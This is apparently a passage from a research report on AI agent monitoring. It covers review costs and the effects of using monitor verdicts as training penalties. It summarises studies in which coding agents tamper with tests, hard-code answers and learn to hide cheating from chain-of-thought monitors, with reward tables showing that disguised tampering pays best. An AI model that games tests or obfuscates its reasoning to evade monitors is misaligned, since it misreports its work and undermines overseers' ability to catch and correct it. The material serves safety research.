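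A firm that rents its agents can't run activation probes on them, so its first screen has to be something like a script that checks each diff. Suppose a firm has 50 developers and 2,000 agent runs a month. The script flags the 20% of runs that change existing tests or the test configuration, and the firm samples 5% of the rest. A model then reads 24% of the runs, or 480 a month. At 50 cents each, within the 26 to 84 cents per task that Biyani and Dvijotham reported for their checks, this costs $240. If the model refers a tenth of those runs to a person who spends 15 minutes on each, the human review takes 12 hours and costs $1,200 at an assumed $100 an hour.

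Staff time costs this firm five times as much as the computing, and the total of $1,440 a month is affordable. If 0.1% of its runs are bad, it has two a month, and finding both would work out to $720 per bad run. That is a lot to pay to find a rounding error but very little to find a deleted customer database, so it makes sense for the firm to focus on runs that can reach real systems.

The firm can't afford round-the-clock response. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. That would be nearly a tenth of its developers. For dangerous commands, it has to rely on permissions and sandboxes, which work without anyone watching. It also can't learn much from its random sample of only 80 runs a month. Even if all 80 are clean, up to 3.75% of unflagged runs could still be bad. A year of clean samples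 would lower that bound to about 0.3%, if the firm kept the same agent all year.

Several figures that would make such budgets more reliable are not public. OpenAI's August estimate isn't broken down by stage, and the post doesn't give the hours staff spend on alerts or the cost of pausing a run that turns out to be harmless. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found because that would require incident histories, monitoring volumes and review-throughput data that only developers have. They want developers to report a few measures regularly, including the share of activity monitored, the time from alert to intervention, and the number of agent pull requests relative to reviewers' capacity. Since exact figures could show an attacker where coverage is thin, they suggest publishing only aggregates and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

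## What happens when a monitor's verdict is used in training

People have to keep reviewing flags for as long as an agent keeps taking shortcuts. A developer that trains its own models could instead try to remove the shortcuts by lowering the agent's reward whenever the existing monitor flags a run. The number of flags will very likely fall, but this may be because the agent has started to do honest work or because it has learned to take shortcuts that the monitor doesn't flag.

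### How a penalty changes what pays

In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, an agent typically earns a reward R of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A monitor's verdict can enter as a deduction:

training reward = R − λm

Here m is the monitor's score, from 0 for a run that looks honest to 1 for a run that looks like cheating, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that received a higher reward than its others.

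Suppose an agent meets the shop's rounding bug many times during training, and the monitor reads only its reasoning. These figures are invented, with λ = 1:

| What the agent does | Tests pass | Monitor flags it | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to repair the function | 40% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Loosens the test and writes about doing so | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
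| Loosens the test after innocent-looking reasoning | 100% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With the penalty, an honest repair gets a higher average reward than open tampering, but disguised tampering still gets the highest. Increasing λ doesn't change this, because the monitor flags honest repairs and disguised tampering equally often, so the penalty lowers their average rewards by the same amount. With λ = 10, an honest repair would have an average reward of −0.10, so the agent would get a higher reward by submitting nothing, as long as the monitor didn't flag empty submissions.

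Training can reinforce only what the agent tries. If the agent rarely tampers without writing about it first, the penalty will mostly push it towards honest repairs, at least for a while. Once this disguised tampering happens regularly, training will reinforce it more strongly than anything else in the table.

### Early gains, then obfuscation

Baker and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a less advanced reasoning model than the one in their detection experiment. Each task gave the agent a small codebase with some failing unit tests and rewarded it if every test passed. The agent could edit the tests and the program that runs them, although its instructions told it not to. The researchers left this opening so that they could measure cheating. They counted a run as cheating if the final code passed all the tests but failed at least one after they reverted the agent's test edits. This check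 misses hard-coded answers, but the researchers found by reading runs that editing the tests was the shortcut agents learned most easily.

The monitor was GPT-4o, and this time it read only the chain of thought. One agent trained on test results alone, while a second received a reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag.

| | Rewarded for passing tests | Rewarded for passing tests without a flag |
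|---|---|---|
| Genuine solutions | Fewer | More, throughout training |
| Cheating late in training | Most common | Less common, but still at a significant rate |
| Monitor's recall late in training | Close to 100% | Close to zero |

The second agent was better at the work and cheated less. But when it did cheat, its reasoning no longer revealed the intent, which is called obfuscation. A developer who couldn't revert the test edits and rerun the tests would have seen an agent that passed its tests and that the monitor didn't flag.

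"Light pressure" in this experiment means a short period of training against the monitor, not a small λ. Early on, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and did not cheat more. The researchers also let each agent retry a task until the monitor accepted a solution, up to 32 attempts. From about a quarter of the way into training, the chance that the accepted solution was a cheat rose quickly for the penalised agent and stayed low for the unpenalised one. By the midpoint, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised agent's attempts, which is inconvenient but is something a developer would notice.

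Training against a monitor can keep increasing the kind of cheating the monitor misses, because training changes the agent. Retrying flagged runs also selects for runs that the monitor misses, but it leaves the agent unchanged.

The set-up made obfuscation easier than it would be in OpenAI's current system, because a monitor that could see the agent's actions would have seen the edited test. Baker and colleagues also think that more complicated shortcuts may be hard to take without explicit reasoning. They expect this to become less of an obstacle as models improve, and GPT-6 Astra's ability to do long tasks with no written reasoning suggests that it already has.

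### The same result on open models

For a while, the only demonstration of obfuscation came from OpenAI's internal models, which outsiders couldn't examine. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reproduced it on open models in two environments. The agent could earn the reward honestly in one, which used short Python problems, but only by hacking in the other, called Largest Island. The Python result is more informative. In Largest Island, an agent gets no reward unless it hacks and escapes the monitor, so obfuscation is almost the only thing training could have produced.

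The researchers also trained simple probes on the models' internal states while the models were reasoning. The probes' recall stayed high after the models had learned to evade the monitor that read the text. But the reward depended only on the task and the text monitor, so training didn't reward the models for evading the probes. The result supports using probes as a second source of evidence, but it doesn't show that they would still work if they were part of the reward.

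A low monitor score after training is hard to interpret even when one knows everything about the set-up. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short Python problems with a penalty from one of two monitors that estimate how early in its reasoning the model settles on an answer. They ran each set-up three times, changing only the random seed. In all six runs, the median monitor score at the end was exactly zero. The share of final answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%:

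| Monitor used in the penalty | Median monitor score, all three runs | Hacking share in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Checks five points in the reasoning | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Checks one early point | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

The model was small and the researchers chose training settings in which hacking was already known to be common, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial agents. The lesson that does carry over is that a monitor can work before training and fail afterwards. Both monitors distinguished honest runs from hacking runs reasonably well before training, but neither could identify afterwards which runs had gone wrong. Zhou and Tao conclude that a developer needs a check on behaviour that is separate from the monitor, such as the hidden tests used in their study.

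### Penalising actions

A developer can avoid grading the reasoning by penalising what the agent does. Alibaba's Qwen team took this approach in *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026. It began with the automated review of training runs that an earlier section mentioned, and compared each risky behaviour with success on the tests:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed | Correlation with passing (phi) |
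|---|---|---|---|
| Test tampering | 3.69% | 47% | −0.051 |
| Tampering with the test runner or its surroundings | 8.25% | 41% | −0.113 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 52% | −0.112 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72% | +0.054 |

Phi measures the association between two yes-or-no facts on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, and all four values are weak. For comparison, 60% of all runs passed. The Qwen team had already removed later commits from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, and it suggests that such measures reduced the reward available from several known shortcuts. The values could also be negative because agents may tamper mainly on hard tasks that they would have failed anyway. The correlations can't distinguish between these two explanations. If the second is right, tampering could still increase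 reward on the tasks where honest attempts receive none.

Retrieving solutions was the behaviour associated with success, so the team built its penalty mainly around lookups. During training, a monitor checks each run's commands, network access, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch against a list of patterns, such as a search for the original pull request. A match lowers the reward for the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of runs, concentrating on those that passed or triggered the monitor, and recurring new shortcuts are added to the list. The team considers these updates essential because a stronger model may find shortcuts missing from the first list.

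These are the averages over three versions of the SWE-bench coding benchmark. The total is the sum of the first two rows:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Flagged, whether or not it passed | 37.8% | 1.3% |

The unmonitored model passed nearly eight percentage points more tasks, so anyone who looked only at the overall pass rate would have preferred it. During that model's training, the overall pass rate could stay high while the rate of unflagged passes fell sharply.

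The result is weaker because the monitor that sets the penalty also counts the hacks. The drop from 37.8% to 1.3% could mean that the agent stopped looking up solutions, or that it found ways to look them up that weren't on the list. Zhou and Tao's runs show how different those two outcomes can be. The rise in unflagged passes is encouraging, and the reviewing agent gives some protection, but a separate check on a sample of the unflagged passes would be more convincing. The table also gives little evidence about loosened assertions, since the patterns described are mostly about finding an existing fix.

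### Penalising internal states

HackTrace, which Jiang and colleagues released in October 2026, uses the numbers a model computes while it writes code as evidence. The researchers collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked on programming-contest problems. Each run had at most three turns of up to 600 tokens. The model could rewrite the test file in some runs but could change only its solution in others.

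GPT-5.4 judged whether each run's final files contained a shortcut, except for a group of failed runs with unchanged tests, which a rule labelled as honest. The researchers labelled attempted and successful shortcuts separately. An attempt is any test tampering, hard-coding, special-casing or bypass of the evaluation, and it counts as successful if the run also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one. If the agent that loosened the 5.35 test had left another visible test failing, its run would count as an attempt but not as a success.

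In the training runs with editable tests, only 294 of 11,003 attempts succeeded, so a detector trained to recognise successes learns to classify nearly all attempts as innocent. Such detectors scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at ranking attempts above honest runs, while detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.96 and 0.998.

Those scores are AUC values (short for "area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half:

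AUC = P(score of bad run > score of good run) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Jiang and colleagues compare only runs on the same problem and then average over problems, so a detector cannot raise its score by identifying which problems are easy to cheat on.

The best practical version of HackTrace reached 0.997, so it misordered about three pairs in a thousand. It combines small classifiers that read the model's internal states with 22 simple features of the finished code and tests. It takes about 8 milliseconds, because the model has already computed the states. Probes that read the model's states after a question about whether it answered truthfully took 31 to 33 milliseconds and scored slightly lower.

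This version finds 99% of the shortcuts at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of good runs. About a fifth of the test runs contained a shortcut, and precision would be much lower where shortcuts are rare.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. The reward had the form given above and used a version of the monitor that reads only internal states. GPT-5.4 judged the results on held-out problems, so the evaluation did not rely on the monitor used in the reward. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions involved cheating. With λ set to 2 or 10, the share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

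With a penalty, only 16–17% of attempts passed the hidden tests and were honest, meaning that the judge found no shortcut. Without a penalty, the share was 3–6%.

Smaller penalties did much worse. In one of the training set-ups, the results were:

| λ | Reward for a shortcut that passes and gets the maximum monitor score | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
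| 0 | 1 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 27% |

The second column explains most of this. An honest attempt that fails earns about 0. With λ at 0.5, a shortcut earns more than that even when the monitor flags it with full confidence, so training keeps reinforcing it on hard problems without the agent having to hide anything. A developer who sees cheating persist despite a penalty should compare these rewards before suspecting obfuscation.

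One penalty in the study, based on a classifier that used word frequencies in the code, did lead to evasion. By step 240, the classifier's AUC on the agent's passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating was back up to 46% of passing solutions in training. HackTrace, which was not used in that reward, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

It isn't known whether HackTrace would work as well for a commercial agent. An 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to change its internal states in ways that a larger one could. Training lasted 120 steps in the main comparison and at most 360, which may be too short to show the trouble Baker and colleagues saw, since that began only after some initial gains. Contest problems are also short and self-contained, and they lack the ambiguity of a colleague's request. The researchers didn't test deliberate attacks on the detector.

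The prompts used to collect the runs also told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When the researchers removed that phrase, shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9% of runs with read-only tests. In runs with editable tests, the rate did not fall (16.3% before, 19.5% after), so being able to edit the tests seems to have mattered more in those runs than the wording of the prompt.

### Reasoning graded by accident

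OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally trained models on graded reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders, the language models that score runs during training, had been able to read the chain of thought of the models they scored. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the disclosure and assesses OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI found the problem by running a new system that automatically detects such grading over its past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs.

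OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. Its evidence was of three kinds:

- Graders that could read the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that couldn't.
- The models' scores on its monitorability evaluations stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score. It didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
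- In separate experiments, various amounts of training on graded reasoning didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. All but one of those experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees. It estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these measurements to detect. Suppose 15,000 of a million training runs went to the affected grader, and the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those 15,000, or 15 runs. If the grader marked down only those 15, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its score on a general monitorability test stayed the same.

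The comparison of graders couldn't rule this out. Two graders that can't read the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time merely because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide an effect of 1%. OpenAI's training runs are also so large that a tiny fraction of one may be larger than most published experiments. Redwood Research estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the models learned to leave out such warning signs. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they consider this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

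Even if it happened, a monitor would probably still catch a damaging action, because the model would have to reason about how to carry it out. But developers would lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model. This argument seems reasonable, although it assumes that models will keep reasoning in writing before they act. Redwood Research adds that it won't convince readers who suspect OpenAI of selectively reporting results.

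Anthropic's accident affected a larger share of training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the accident exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to graders in about 8% of training episodes and was at least the second independent incident of its kind. The two companies' percentages don't show which accident did more damage, because that also depends on how much the graders reacted to what they read.

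### How monitoring can shape a model indirectly

A monitor's verdicts can influence what an agent writes even if the developer keeps them out of the reward, for example when the developer uses them to decide what to fix. During OpenAI's training runs, Baker and colleagues used flagged runs to decide which faulty environments to repair. Suppose agents have found 100 shortcuts and the monitor flags 95. After the repairs, training still rewards the five that the monitor couldn't detect. When they wrote, the researchers had found no evidence of this effect and expected it to be very slight. Leaving known faults in place would be worse than accepting this risk.

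Grading only the output can also change the reasoning. OpenAI had proposed this kind of grading to keep reasoning readable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways it can fail. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. And because the model's answer follows from its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces both. The paper offers mitigations that improve the trade-off. The finding also applies to the Qwen team's design, since penalising commands could discourage the sentences that usually precede them.

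Training can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor in ways that have little to do with monitors. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, and Redwood Research says the new model may inherit reasoning that was already hard to monitor. Redwood considers it very plausible that this and the grading of outputs both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning, and it warns against focusing too much on that one mistake. Baker and colleagues add that pressure can come from penalties for long reasoning, and from users who choose between answers after seeing a summary of the reasoning behind each. They think such subtle pressures probably matter less than training directly against a monitor that reads the reasoning.

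### Whether to use the verdict

The argument for keeping verdicts out of the reward is that they are more useful as evidence. When an agent cheats openly, its developer can see which tasks are faulty and what kind of model the training has produced, and can then fix the cause. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning unrestricted, even if the resulting model is slightly less capable or costs more to run. Using verdicts in the reward could also make safety evaluations less reliable. OpenAI warns that if agents can reshape their reasoning when they know someone is watching, these evaluations could overestimate how safe they are.

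Even if the verdict is left out of training, the tests still reward shortcuts. In HackTrace's experiments, more than four in five passing solutions ended up as cheats. Repairing the tasks so that shortcuts are no longer rewarded is the better solution where it works, because no penalty is then needed. It won't always work, since an agent may need the internet for a legitimate part of a task and find the answer there, and nobody can foresee every gap in a large set of tests. In such cases, the developer realistically has to choose between penalising cheating, with some risk of obfuscation, and ending up with an agent that has practised cheating throughout its training.

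The effect of training on a monitor's verdict depends heavily on what the monitor reads. A penalty on the command that opens the finished fix is harder to evade than a penalty on a sentence about wanting to open it. The agent can drop the sentence and still cheat, but to avoid using the command it has to find another way to the answer. So there is a reasonable case for penalising a short list of actions that are wrong whatever the agent was thinking, and a much weaker one for penalising reasoning. The case for penalising internal states is somewhere between the two. HackTrace's results are good, but Zhou and Tao cite several studies in which models learned to evade monitors that read internal states.

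The result of training on a monitor's verdict depends even more on whether the developer has a measure of cheating that isn't used in training. Baker and colleagues note that with a reliable measure of this kind, they could have stopped training early and kept the gains. Hidden tests can provide one for tasks with known answers. For other tasks, a second monitor that is left out of the reward can provide a less reliable one. The developer also has to avoid using the second monitor to choose between versions of the model. A team that keeps adjusting λ until the second monitor stops flagging cheating is selecting for models that get past that monitor too.
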